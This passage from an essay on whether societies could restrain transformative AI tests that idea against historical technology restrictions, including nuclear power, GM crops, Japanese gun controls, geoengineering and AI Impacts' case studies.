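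Erdil and Besiroglu are probably right about competition between great powers, but military and civilian AI could follow different precedents. The United States built thousands of nuclear warheads in the same years that it made nuclear power stations too expensive to build. It could likewise race to develop military AI while its hospitals, courts and planning offices restricted civilian AI much as its regulators restricted reactors. Growth would then depend mainly on the civilian rules, for which nuclear energy is the better precedent.

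### Technologies that left no trace

Any list of technologies that transformed the economy leaves out those that someone blocked. Suppose ten inventions could each have raised output tenfold, but societies permanently blocked eight of them. Economic historians would see the growth from the other two, have no statistics on what the eight might have done, and conclude that nobody had ever blocked such a technology.

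*Paths Untaken* makes a similar point about weapons. People remember the dangerous ones that governments built but mostly forget the ones that governments rejected. When people do remember a rejected technology, they often assume it could never have worked. The essay therefore suggests that restraint has been more common than most people think.

This weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from history, but by less than the invented example implies. A blocked technology leaves no trace only if every society refused it and nobody tried it later. Few inventions meet that condition. The ribbon loom, the threshing machine and the GM soybean all did well somewhere, which is how historians know what was lost where they were banned. Hidden delays are much more likely. If guilds or rulers had delayed the Industrial Revolution from the seventeenth century to the eighteenth, no one could tell from the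 growth statistics that it was late.

Collections of restricted technologies have the opposite bias, because their compilers look for cases where restriction succeeded. *Paths Untaken* includes England's mechanical sawmills, which inventors and investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. It also includes electric cars, which sold as well as petrol cars in America around 1900, and attributes their decline to petrol cars' more masculine image and buyers' wish to go touring. But petrol cars also went further between stops, and for most of the following century batteries were too weak to compete. Electric cars lost because they were worse, so their decline is not evidence that people can give up a better technology.

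The essay's list also includes a ban on firearms in Japan that supposedly lasted 250 years. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, licensed gunsmiths and controlled ownership, but they did not abolish guns, and farmers kept large numbers to drive animals off their crops. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made famous the claim that the shoguns replaced the country's many muskets with swords, which later historians have disputed. Warriors needed fewer guns because the country was at peace. Japanese lords began buying modern rifles after American warships arrived in 1853, and armies were fighting a civil war with them by 1868. At most, the case suggests that a state can neglect a weapon while it has no serious enemies. It is not evidence about economic growth, because muskets did not increase production except by protecting crops.

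AI Impacts has made the most careful attempt to collect cases with real money at stake. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values the three it has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
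|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid pandemic | Ethics boards |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local, then national, opposition |

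Geoengineering is the most striking case. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which any large country could afford alone, but none has tried it. AI Impacts' estimates are rough, however. In its essay on the project, for example, it says only that faster vaccine trials might have saved "billions or trillions" of dollars. The benefits of geoengineering would also come mostly in the future, and nobody has shown that it is safe.

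Even the highest figure is small compared with the predictions for AI. A tenfold rise in gross world product would be worth about $1,000 trillion a year, a hundred times the top estimate for geoengineering. AI Impacts says its biggest reason for doubt is that it is unclear who could have collected the money in these cases. Nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months sooner. Because the gains would mainly have gone to others, these cases are weak evidence that people would give up large gains of their own.

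### What lasting restrictions have in common

The cases differ too much for statistics, but the same questions can be asked of each.

| Restriction | Possible gain | Who could defect | Substitute | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on exporting machines | Very large | Artisans and smugglers | Hand work, at much higher cost | 1695 to 1843 | Machines spread abroad |
| Ribbon loom in Germany | Large, for one product | Cities outside the Empire | Older looms | About 80 years | Industry grew in Basel |
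| Nuclear power in the United States and parts of Europe | About 1% of GDP | Other countries | Coal and gas | About 50 years so far | Much less use; some imports |
| GM crops in Europe | About 0.3% of GDP | Farmers abroad | Ordinary seed and imported feed | Since 1998 | Little planting; large imports |
| Supersonic flight over the United States | Under 1% of GDP | Nobody | Ordinary jets | 52 years | No flights |
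| Human germline editing | Small for decades | Skilled laboratories | Embryo screening | Since the 1990s | Three known births |
| Nuclear weapons | Security, not output | States with reactors | Allies' protection | Since 1970 | Nine countries have them |

Restrictions on use have lasted longest where the technology's gain was about 1% of output or less. AI's predicted gain is far larger, but it will not arrive all at once. By mid-2026 AI had raised American productivity by at most 0.4%, a gain in the same range as that from GM crops. A government could therefore restrict AI now at about the cost Europe accepted when it restricted GM crops. Europe's cost stayed small, but the cost of restricting AI would rise every year as AI improved.

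People also accept restrictions on a technology more easily when they have a good substitute. For human-level AI, the substitute is human labour, which already does nearly all the work and provides a standard of living people are used to. Human labour would stop being a good substitute once voters had grown used to goods and services that human workers could not supply at the same price.

Most of the other outcomes depended on people or places that didn't go along with the restriction. About a thousand artisans were enough to carry British methods to France, and a single city took over the ribbon trade. AI software can spread even more easily, so a restriction would depend on the scarcity of advanced chips, which may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. AI companies and smaller groups also keep publishing ways to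 train a model across computers in different places, which would make a secret project harder to find.

Strong norms can restrict a technology without inspections, as they have with cloning. According to AI Impacts, norms work best while a field is young and small. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI research is a large, established field, and many thousands of people have built careers on it. *Paths Untaken* adds that restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop and produced nothing to sell along the way. AI companies have profitable products at every stage of development and can keep the gains.

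Two features of the nuclear case could still work in favour of restricting AI. Regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so an agency with the power to refuse tends to use it. Memorable accidents also sustain public support for restrictions. People still cite Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, four decades after it exploded. AI has had no accident on that scale, but one could give a new agency the same lasting support. However, AI Impacts warns that restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power might not be enough. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of reactors, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

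Timing therefore matters more for AI than it did for most of the other technologies. *The Closing Window* argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, or keep it only by accepting great economic and political damage, even if nearly everyone comes to agree that restraint is necessary. Nobody knows how many chips would have to spread, or how capable a model would have to be, before that happened, and governments might find out only after they had lost the ability to act.
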